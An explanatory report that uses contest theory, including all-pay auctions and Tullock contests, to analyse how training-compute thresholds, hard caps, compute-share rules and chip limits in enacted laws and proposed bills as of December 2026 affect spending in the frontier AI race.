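# Training-compute limits as effort caps in the AI race

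## Background: training compute and contests in which everyone pays

A training-compute limit is a rule whose legal consequences depend on how much computation a developer uses to train an AI model. The mildest versions require a company to tell a government about a large training run, while the strictest proposals would forbid anyone in the world to train beyond a fixed size. A handful of frontier developers (companies or state programmes that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached) are already in a race. Each spends billions of dollars, and those that fall behind do not get the money back. Economists call the study of such rivalries contest theory. Much of their work concerns lobbying, promotions and research races, but one of its central problems applies directly to compute limits, namely how the stronger and the weaker rival respond to a limit on how much effort either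 may make.

### What training compute measures

Training a model means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve, and every adjustment takes a great many additions and multiplications. One such operation, on numbers with a decimal point, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total number of FLOP that go into training a model is its training compute. (FLOP per second, which looks almost the same on the page, is the speed of a chip.)

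The count covers only the final training run, which produces the finished model. A large language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). The count excludes experiments, synthetic data and abandoned models, which together cost more than the final run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on final runs. For the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were about 12 and 23 per cent. A project's total compute can rise even when the compute in its final run falls. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but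 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, thinks it likely that OpenAI used more on GPT-5 when experiments are included.

Training with more FLOP usually produces a better model, but how much better depends on the method. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) splits the path from money to performance into two conversions. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget b = f_h(i), where f_h is the price-performance of the hardware. That budget yields performance p = f_a(b), where f_a is algorithmic efficiency, the performance a developer gets from each unit of compute. Both conversions improve with time. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

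Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a fixed reference method. If a developer's methods need a third as many FLOP as the reference method to reach the same performance, 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute counts as 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

Those are realistic magnitudes. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that Grok 4, the largest run it had on record in mid-2026, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Developers publish little about newer models, but in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification that this includes reinforcement learning. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" may not include the company's largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and he assumes 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5. *Over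 Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's earlier speculation, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, that Mythos took around 10²⁷. The frontier runs of 2026 therefore probably took between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, though only the lower figure comes from a developer. Nesov also guesses that methods new in 2026 roughly triple effective compute, in which case a developer could use 10²⁶ FLOP to match a 3 × 10²⁶ run that used older methods.

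Denain and Wu convert FLOP into money by dividing them by the number a chip actually performs in an hour and multiplying by the chip's hourly rent. Their calculation uses Nvidia's H800, which peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and reaches perhaps 15 to 35 per cent of that in pretraining. At 25 per cent and $2 an hour, 10²⁶ FLOP take about 112 million chip-hours, or 50,000 chips running for three months, and cost about $225 million (own calculation). Using the ends of Denain and Wu's ranges gives costs from $120 million to $560 million. Reinforcement learning uses the chips less fully, so it costs more per FLOP.

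### A contest in which the losers pay too

In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins but every bidder pays its bid. This fits lobbying fairly well, since politicians do not usually return the losing side's contributions. *Caps on Political Lobbying*, by Che and Gale, models two lobbyists competing for a political favour. Both know what the favour is worth to each of them, they bid at the same time, and a tie gives each an equal chance of winning. Che and Gale note that the all-pay auction also suits research and development contests.

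In an AI race, a developer's bid, or effort, is the money it spends on training. The prize is commercial or strategic leadership, and a developer's prize value is how much money winning is worth to it. A compute limit caps bids because it restricts how many FLOP a developer may use, and therefore how much it can usefully spend on them. The limit is a hard cap if no developer can exceed it at any price.

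Suppose a leader values winning at $10 billion and a laggard values it at $6 billion. The leader's only advantage here is that it values winning more, but cheaper chips or better methods would have a similar effect. The sums are illustrative and, if anything, low. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though that covers far more than training runs.

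### The race without a cap

Suppose each developer picks a fixed budget. If the laggard spends $4 billion, the leader can win by spending slightly more. The laggard then loses its $4 billion and would have done better to stay out. But if the laggard stays out, the leader needs to spend only a token sum, and the laggard could then enter and win cheaply. So no pair of fixed budgets is an equilibrium (a pair of plans in which neither side would gain by changing only its own).

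In equilibrium, each developer draws its training budget at random, with probabilities that leave its rival unable to gain by changing its own strategy. Companies do not actually set budgets this way, so the randomness is more plausible as a description of what a rival can predict. Each developer knows roughly how the other tends to spend, but learns the actual amount too late to respond.

The lotteries follow from a few steps, with all sums in billions of dollars.

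The laggard never spends more than 6, because it would then lose money even if it were certain to win. The leader can therefore secure the prize by spending 6 (strictly, slightly more) and keep 10 − 6 = 4, so it will not follow any plan that earns less.

Both developers' lotteries include budgets arbitrarily close to zero. If one developer always spent at least some positive amount, its rival would have no reason to spend anything between zero and that amount, and the first developer could then lower its minimum at no risk. The two cannot both have a positive chance of spending exactly zero, since either could then gain by adding a dollar to win outright. So at least one developer always spends something, and its rival's chance of winning, and therefore its expected gain, approaches zero as the rival's budget does. In equilibrium, every budget in a developer's lottery must yield the same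 average gain, or the developer would drop the worse ones, so the rival's expected gain must be zero. That rival must be the laggard, because the leader can secure a gain of 4.

This fixes the leader's lottery. Write L(b) for the probability that the leader spends b or less. A laggard that spends b wins with that probability, and its expected gain has to be zero:

6 × L(b) − b = 0, so L(b) = b/6.

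The leader is thus equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and 6, and its average is 3. Since neither developer has reason to go above the other's maximum, both lotteries stop at 6. At that budget the leader wins for certain and gains exactly 4, so it must gain 4 at every other budget too. With G(b) for the probability that the laggard spends b or less,

10 × G(b) − b = 4, so G(b) = 0.4 + b/10.

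At b = 0 this gives 0.4, so the laggard stays out of the race 40% of the time. The rest of the time it is equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and 6, so its overall average spending is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The leader wins whenever the laggard stays out and half the time when the laggard enters, so its probability of winning is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The gains are then 0.7 × 10 − 3 = 4 for the leader and 0.3 × 6 − 1.8 = 0 for the laggard, as expected.

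Che and Gale give the same results for any two prize values, with v₁ for the leader's and v₂ for the laggard's:

| | General formula | v₁ = 10, v₂ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance of winning | 1 − v₂/(2v₁) | 0.7 |
| Laggard's chance of spending nothing | 1 − v₂/v₁ | 0.4 |
| Leader's average spending | v₂/2 | $3 billion |
| Laggard's average spending | (v₂/v₁)(v₂/2) | $1.8 billion |
| Total average spending | v₂(v₁ + v₂)/(2v₁) | $4.8 billion |
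| Leader's expected gain | v₁ − v₂ | $4 billion |
| Laggard's expected gain | 0 | 0 |

At $225 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, the leader's average budget buys about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the laggard's about 8 × 10²⁶ (own calculation). These amounts are around the top of the range for 2026.

The leader spends little to stay ahead because the laggard is cautious. If winning is worth $10 billion to the leader and $6 billion to the laggard, the leader spends $3 billion on average, since the laggard never spends more than $6 billion and often spends nothing. If winning is worth $10 billion to both, each spends $5 billion on average, wins half the time and expects to gain nothing. Lowering one developer's value to $6 billion cuts average total spending from $10 billion to $4.8 billion and gives the other an expected gain of $4 billion.

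The leader's average spending, v₂/2, depends only on the laggard's prize value, so the leader still spends 3 on average if its own prize value doubles to 20. It wins more often, 85 per cent of the time, because the laggard now stays out 70 per cent of the time and averages only 0.9 (own calculation). If the laggard had kept entering as often as before, the leader would have gained by spending 6 every time, and the laggard would then have had no reason to enter. Che and Gale call this power to discourage a weaker rival the ability to "preempt", and a low enough cap removes it.

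### Where the analogy strains

The loser of an all-pay auction gets nothing, but a developer in second place still has a useful model and sells access to it. Some of that income doesn't depend on what the developer spent. The calculation can account for this part by defining prize value as the difference between winning and losing, so a leader that would earn 14 in first place and 4 in second has a prize value of 10. Income that grows with spending lowers the true cost of effort. If both developers earn back half of every dollar they spend on training, the contest is the same as one with prize values of 20 and 12 instead of 10 and 6. Average spending doubles to 6 and 3.6, while the leader still wins 70 per cent of the time (own calculation). The dollar figures in the example are therefore unreliable as forecasts, but the odds are more reliable, provided both developers recover a similar share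 of their spending. A leader with many more customers would probably recover more than the laggard, and its advantage would then be wider than the prize values suggest.

The model also fits poorly with the number of serious competitors. Che and Gale note that with more than two bidders and no cap, only the two who value the prize most bid anything. Yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that five developers were each using the equivalent of more than 600,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with OpenAI probably first and SpaceXAI probably fifth. Perhaps each developer thinks it is close to the top, or they expect to share the prize. Pilz and colleagues give reasons to expect either a concentrated or a divided market. An early leader may lock in network effects and economies of scale, and where models compete directly, as in trading or law, a slightly better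 one may take most of the reward. But many applications have a ceiling on useful performance, and smaller developers catch up as the leader approaches it.

Nobody knows what leadership in AI is worth. Che and Gale assume that each bidder knows both valuations, but they argue that their results do not depend crucially on this assumption, because the gap between the bidders produces them. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so in a race where outsiders, and possibly the developers, cannot be sure who the leader is.

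The assumption that the highest effort always wins is harder to defend. GPT-4.5 was very large by the standards of early 2025, but Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes that OpenAI itself thought it worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. In another family of contest models, which goes back to Gordon Tullock (1980), more effort improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the AI race this way.

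The race continues after a lab wins the first prize. Followers learn from published work, rumour and the leader's own model. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on them. Part of the leader's spending in one round therefore lowers followers' costs in the next, although Denain and Wu find their evidence too thin to tell how much followers save. A single-auction model omits these savings, as well as any outcome in which everyone loses, such as in Gan's model, where a catastrophe at one lab destroys every lab's stake.

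## Establish what the rule limits

In the auction, effort is a sum of money. Legislators need a measure that a company can count and an inspector can check, and most have chosen the compute used to train a single model. That compute may be a small part of what a developer spends to win, so anyone judging a rule should first work out which spending it limits.

### How to read a compute rule

The first step is to find what the rule counts, which is usually in the definitions rather than in the article that sets the duties. Lawmakers can count the compute behind one model, the total compute of all a developer's runs, the share of a company's compute that goes to a particular use, or the chips and data centres it owns. If a definition covers only pretraining, a developer can move work into reinforcement learning and stay under the limit.

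The next step is to find out whom the rule binds. Compute is rarely the only possible test for which models need regulation. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists benchmark scores, revenue, numbers of users, uses and parameter counts as other options. Duties can also fall on companies other than the developer. California's failed bill SB 1047 would have bound compute providers and auditors too, as CSIS notes in *Toward a Federal Framework*, but the later California and New York laws bind only developers.

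Rules also differ in what happens when a developer reaches the threshold. At a notch, the developer may continue but takes on legal duties that raise its costs by a fixed amount. At a hard cap, it must stop. A licence works like a notch if officials approve nearly everyone and like a hard cap if they refuse.

The last thing to establish is who can change the threshold. If it is written into a statute, only the legislature can change it, while an agency with authority over the threshold could raise or lower it faster. A 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would require government testing for developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and only Congress could change that figure.

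### The enacted thresholds

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest general threshold of the enacted rules. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Recital 111 includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in that total, whereas the usual count leaves out synthetic data. A model whose final run took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore still exceed the threshold.

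A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may designate a smaller model that does pose such a risk. Providers of designated models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025 to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act.

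President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set reporting thresholds for AI models and computing clusters but did not prohibit any training. A company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences, had to tell the government about its training activities, its protection of the finished model and the results of its safety tests. Owners also had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. The thresholds were provisional, and the Commerce Secretary could replace them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

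California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold for models. The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages. Any developer that exceeds it must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer whose corporate group also has annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Penalties reach $1 million per violation. A state department reviews the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

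SB 53's duties therefore increase at two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. A company with $2 billion in revenue takes on every duty when it trains its first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, while a start-up that trains the same model takes on the lighter duties at once and the rest if its revenue passes $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027 and also use the 10²⁶ threshold. All three laws require safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. New York shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Illinois adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). None of the three laws limits how large a model a developer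 may train.

### The federal bills and the dispute over 10²⁵

Congress has passed no equivalent. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals under consideration in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

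The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, is closest to the state laws. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text from Trahan's office, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), also from her office, counts any substantial modification toward that total and sorts developers into tiers, each with all the duties of the tiers below. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a new Under Secretary of Commerce could change the thresholds. Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version contains no binding federal safety standards.

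Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Developers could still spend any amount on training, but the possibility that officials would refuse approval lowers the expected value of the prize.

Only the SAFE AI Act could cap effort itself. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the discussion draft on 2 December. It would allow CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", as Hashim and colleagues quote it. Compute is the most obvious input, so CAISI could in principle impose a hard cap on it, but Congress would vote on that power without knowing what the cap would be. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, though the emergency power to halt a model would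 begin almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, reserves that power for serious and immediate dangers.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, and the argument over where to set the threshold has mostly been about this draft. It treats models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St. in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). At the end of November, he added that the threshold is about 100 times below the 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold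 Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) also reports his worry that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

The worry about small companies has some basis. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $22 million at the earlier estimate of $225 million per 10²⁶ FLOP (own calculation), which a well-funded start-up can afford. The factor of 100 is less well supported, because 10²⁷ is at the top of the plausible range for 2026. For most of Anthropic's frontier models, the gap is at most tenfold.

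In public, Anthropic mostly argues for having a law. EconoTimes reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, links federal action to the risks of biological attacks, widespread job losses and a loss of human control. A spokesperson said the draft contains "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Neither argument explains the choice of 10²⁵ as the threshold. Anthropic's disclosure about its own models is a better argument for it. If Anthropic counts training compute the way the law defines it, a law that starts above 10²⁶ misses most of the frontier models that one of the leading companies has built. A threshold of 10²⁵ would also match the European one, so companies that sell in Europe would already be tracking their training compute.

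Lawmakers could protect small companies without raising the compute threshold by adding a test of revenue or research spending. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, published in July 2025, combined thresholds for compute, cost, performance, revenue and research spending, and exempted start-ups.

Safety advocates, by contrast, complain that the leaked draft is too weak. As Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, outside evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The bill would also displace the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, though Anthropic has promised to revise that language. A low threshold can therefore come with light duties, and a reader who compares only the FLOP figures would wrongly rank this bill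 as stricter than the FRONTIER Act.

### Proposals to forbid training

A few proposals would ban training above a set amount of compute worldwide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to cap training runs at around 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. The agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The research ban matters because better algorithms would let developers do more with the permitted compute.

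Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, suggests a higher training ceiling of about 10²⁷ FLOP in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), along with a limit on how fast a system may compute once it is running. His training ceiling is about a thousand times the lower one and would allow nearly all the frontier models of the past three years, all of which the lower one would outlaw.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, works mainly through hardware. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, explain that countries would retrofit chips so that they could run models but not train them. Countries would also make all AI research public. An international slowdown leaves a large stock of chips idle or serving customers, and if the deal collapsed, either side could turn them back to training and advance very quickly. Plan A would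 deter this through mutually assured destruction of compute. It would let training resume when developers made a convincing case that it was safe, whereas a FLOP ceiling applies however safe the model is.

### Why a limit on one run leaves total effort open

Suppose a law forbids any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a run at that limit costs about $225 million. A developer with $3 billion to spend can't put it all into one model, but it can train thirteen models at the limit and release the best.

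How much that undermines the cap depends on how much runs differ in quality. Suppose the same leader and laggard, with prize values of 10 and 6, use the same methods and make every run at the limit. Suppose also that a run's quality is partly luck and that the developer with the best model wins. If the leader makes n₁ runs and the laggard n₂, each of the n₁ + n₂ models is equally likely to be the best, so the leader wins with probability n₁/(n₁ + n₂). This is the simplest form of Tullock's contest, with the number of runs as the effort.

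Write x₁ and x₂ for the two developers' total spending in billions of dollars. All runs cost the same, so the leader's chance of winning is also x₁/(x₁ + x₂). The leader picks x₁ to maximise

10 × x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁,

and the laggard does the same with 6 in place of 10 and x₂ in place of x₁. Each keeps adding runs until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which gives two conditions:

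10x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)² and 6x₁ = (x₁ + x₂)².

It follows that x₁/x₂ = 10/6, x₁ ≈ 2.34 and x₂ ≈ 1.41. The leader makes about ten runs and the laggard about six. Together they spend $3.75 billion, compared with $4.8 billion in the race without a cap. If the law had instead limited each developer to 10²⁶ FLOP across all its runs, they could have spent at most $450 million between them (own calculation).

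Lowering the cap does little to reduce total spending in the race. At 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP per run, each run costs half as much, but the developers do twice as many, so total spending stays at $3.75 billion. The lower cap does make each model smaller, which may be what a regulator wants if the danger comes from large models.

Models from one company share data and code, so their training runs are not independent, and the thirteenth probably adds less than the calculation implies. But developers also learn from each run and can use one model to write training data for the next, which makes additional runs more valuable. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* describes a shift of compute from pretraining models to running them. Some of this compute may be used inside the laboratory, as a step in a more complex training programme. A limit on training compute covers this use only if its definition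 includes it. The EU's definition covers part of it by counting the compute used to generate synthetic data.

None of the per-model definitions covers experiments, which make up a large part of a developer's spending. No enacted threshold adds up the compute of a developer's separate models.

### Limits on shares of a company's compute

A regulator who wants to limit the total can instead divide up everything the company has. Lifland and colleagues propose that an AI company use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve customers and at least 25 per cent for safety work that it publishes. If K is the company's total compute, then what remains for making models more capable is at most

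(1 − 0.70 − 0.25) × K = 0.05K.

The 5 per cent has to cover experiments, failed runs, final training and the AI systems that assist the researchers, so splitting a project into smaller runs does not raise the limit.

One of the largest developers has the equivalent of 600,000 H100s. With 5 per cent of them, or 30,000 chips, a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about five months and leave none of those chips free for experiments. With 66 per cent, the same run would take about twelve days (own calculation, at the chip speeds used earlier).

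However, the limit rises with the company's stock of chips, so a company that doubles its fleet may also double its research. The customer quota also favours companies with many customers, because each unit of compute for capabilities research requires fourteen units of paid or public use. A laggard with good researchers but few users would have to leave chips idle or give its service away.

Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, so Lifland and colleagues would have them check that the safety research is published. A company that used its safety quota to improve its models would then bear the whole cost and share the results with every competitor. They suggest starting with a safety minimum of about 5 per cent, allowing some redactions, and raising the minimum if the work proves useful and doesn't speed up capabilities too much. Even so, they assume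 in their modelling that the 25 per cent set aside for safety advances capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of direct research would, which doubles the effective allowance. As a simpler stopgap, they suggest a pause in which all compute goes to serving customers.

Any such rule needs a reliable record of how the chips are used. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how to make one. The company logs every workload with its chip-hours, its user and the code or model involved, and converts different chips to a common unit. AI and human reviewers then classify the workloads. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies them. In the paper's illustration, a company under no restriction uses 66 per cent of its compute for capabilities, including customer traffic that it later trains on. With pacing, it uses 20 per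 cent for capabilities and 51 per cent for customers.

Dean and Larsen concede that this basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat. With stronger auditing, they think the error could be held to about 6 per cent. An error of that size is tolerable for a 20 per cent limit, but if they mean six percentage points, it exceeds the entire 5 per cent allowance in the August proposal. The boundary between categories also depends on judgement, so a company can mislabel work without intending to deceive.

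Under the Institute for Progress's proposal, analysts would identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks, and the government would encourage companies to move resources elsewhere only once they crossed a threshold.

### Limits on chips and data centres

Hardware limits total effort, however a developer divides it into runs. A cluster at the 2023 order's reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second contains about 100,000 of the H800 chips used in the earlier cost estimate. At 25 per cent of peak speed, it can perform about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year (own calculation). But the order's definition covers machines in one place, and a developer can rent several clusters. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill that lapsed, used the same capacity figure to define a covered data centre.

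Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes an agreement with China to limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each side may build. Power stations and data centres are much easier to see than training runs. But a limit on hardware also restricts the compute available for customers and safety research. Export controls also limit chips, but only for developers in the countries they target.

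The table sorts the rules by how they constrain a developer. The SAFE AI Act is among the hard caps because of the power it would give CAISI, although most of its provisions are ordinary duties.

| Kind | Rule | Where the line is | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notch | EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP per model | In force |
| Notch | US executive order of 2023, models | 10²⁶ per model; 10²³ for biological data | Revoked in January 2025 |
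| Notch | California SB 53 | 10²⁶ per model; more duties above $500 million revenue | In force |
| Notch | New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ per model | Enacted; effective January 2027 |
| Notch | FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ per model in the July text | Bill, since revised |
| Notch | Anthropic's draft bill | 10²⁵ per model | Circulating in Congress |
| Notch (licence) | MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Bill |
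| Hard cap | SAFE AI Act | Limits on inputs, for CAISI to set | Discussion draft |
| Hard cap | Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement | About 10²⁴ per run | Proposal |
| Hard cap | Aguirre's ceilings | About 10²⁷ per model, plus a speed limit | Proposal |
| Share rule | Lifland and colleagues | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety work | Proposal |
| Share rule | Dean and Larsen | Disclosed shares; 20% for capabilities in the illustration | Proposal |
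| Chip limit (reporting only) | US executive order of 2023, clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Chip limit | *AI 2040: Plan A* | Chips retrofitted to run models only | Proposal |
| Chip limit | Continuations | Gigawatts of new data centres | Proposal |

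## Test whether a reporting threshold holds anyone back

The compute thresholds now in force are all notches, meaning that a developer may cross them if it accepts the duties that follow. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that thresholds focus regulators' attention on a smaller set of companies. That attention costs those companies money, so a rule that legislators meant only to inform the government could also lead developers to use less compute in training. Whether it does depends on how much they would gain by crossing the threshold, and a company in the race would gain far more than one outside it.

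### A tax on the last part of the run

Let x be what a developer spends on training a model, T the cost of a run exactly at the threshold, and K the fixed cost of the duties that apply above it. The developer's total cost is x if x ≤ T, and x + K if x > T.

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, so T is about $22.5 million, and K is $5 million. A developer planning a $30 million run pays $12.5 million for the last $7.5 million of training, a tax of 67 per cent on that part. A developer planning a $90 million run pays the same extra $5 million, but the tax on the part above the threshold is only about 7 per cent.

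Whether the smaller developer cuts its training run to avoid K depends on how much revenue the last $7.5 million of training would bring in. Suppose it sells specialised models in a steady market, and its revenue in millions of dollars is 30 × ln(x) plus a constant, where x is its training spending in millions of dollars. Each doubling of training spending then adds about $21 million. Without the law it would spend $30 million, because at that point another dollar of training brings in one more dollar of revenue. If it cuts the run by a quarter, to $22.5 million, it loses 30 × ln(30/22.5) = $8.6 million of revenue and saves $7.5 million. This leaves it $1.1 million worse off, so it will make the cut if K is more than $1.1 million (own calculation).

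Cutting back to the threshold costs a company little because the last dollars of a well-chosen budget bring in barely more than they cost. If the market contains many such companies of different sizes, a K of $5 million holds back every company that would otherwise have spent between $22.5 million and about $39 million. Their runs would cluster at 10²⁵ FLOP, leaving almost none between that level and about 1.7 × 10²⁵ (own calculation). Companies with larger plans would pay the $5 million and train as before.

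### Half the prize

In a winner-take-all race, the last dollar can decide who gets everything. Suppose both rivals train exactly at T. They tie, so a developer with prize value v expects to gain v/2 − T. If it trains slightly more, it wins for certain but takes on the duties, and gains v − T − K. It stays at the threshold only if

v/2 − T ≥ v − T − K, which means K ≥ v/2.

A notch therefore holds a developer at the threshold only if the duties cost at least half its prize value. With prize values of $10 billion and $6 billion, the duties must cost at least $5 billion to hold the leader and $3 billion to hold the laggard. T must also be below $3 billion, or the laggard would lose money by training at the threshold and would drop out. The enacted thresholds are far below that. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $225 million. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimated that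 a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million on generous assumptions about the chips, before adding 50% for bugs and failures.

Compliance costs are probably a tiny fraction of what the test requires. A budget of $50 million a year would pay a hundred specialists $500,000 each, and that seems a high guess for K. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California's SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. K includes only what the law adds, and a company with a safety team would have done some of this work anyway. Even $50 million is one per cent of the amount that would hold back the leader and less than two per cent of the amount for the laggard.

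Fines don't close the gap. A developer can avoid them by complying, so K can't exceed the cost of compliance, however large the fine. The fines are also fairly small. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, a developer would need 3,000 violations to owe $3 billion. The European maximum of 3 per cent of turnover reaches $3 billion only for a company with $100 billion in annual turnover.

The test is strict because it assumes that the slightest extra training wins the race. Suppose instead that a developer's chance of winning equals its share of the two rivals' combined training spending. If both start at $225 million, the leader does best by raising its spending to about $1.28 billion, which gives it an 85 per cent chance of winning. The leader gains about $2.4 billion from this, and the laggard would gain about $1.1 billion from a similar move (own calculation). K would have to reach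 these amounts to hold them back. Both are less than half the earlier values of K, but still more than twenty times the high guess.

Duties can threaten a developer's sales as well as add to its expenses. If regulators must approve a model before release, as under the proposed MONITOR Act, a developer that crosses the threshold might train a winning model and be unable to sell it. Let q be the chance of refusal, and suppose that a refused developer has no smaller model to fall back on. Crossing then wins with probability 1 − q, and the test becomes K ≥ (½ − q) × v. At a refusal rate of 20 per cent, K must be at least $3 billion to hold back the leader and $1.8 billion to hold back the laggard. At 50 per cent, the risk of refusal holds both back even with no compliance cost (own calculation). Delay has a similar effect if a rival can win while officials deliberate.

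### Costs that fall short of the test

A K of $50 million has almost no effect on the race. Each developer again draws its budget from a lottery, and spending a dollar more than T is especially valuable only when the rival is exactly at T, because it turns a tie into a win. If the rival is there with probability a, the extra dollar is worth a × v/2 on average, which equals K in equilibrium. With K in billions of dollars, the laggard therefore trains exactly at T with probability 2K/10, or 1 per cent, and the leader with probability 2K/6, or 1.7 per cent. The probability a reaches one when K is half the prize.

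If K is between $3 billion and $5 billion, the duties would hold back the laggard but not the leader. With K = $4 billion and T = $225 million, if both trained at T, the laggard would stay there, but the leader would gain another $1 billion by crossing the threshold. The laggard could then no longer hope for a tie, and would do better to stay out and save its $225 million. But if the laggard always stayed out, the leader would have no reason to cross.

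These lotteries balance the two:

- The laggard stays out 2.25 per cent of the time and trains exactly at T 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise it crosses and spends an amount spread evenly up to $2 billion on training.
- The leader trains exactly at T 7.5 per cent of the time and barely above it about 63 per cent of the time. Otherwise it also spends an amount spread evenly up to $2 billion.

With or without the law, the leader expects to gain $4 billion from any of its budgets and the laggard expects to gain nothing. But the law raises the leader's chance of winning from 70 to 82 per cent.

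| Cost of the duties, K | Leader crosses | Laggard crosses | Leader wins | Total training spending | Total including duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 57.8% | 70% | $4.8 billion | $4.8 billion |
| $50 million | 95.4% | 57.3% | 70% | $4.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
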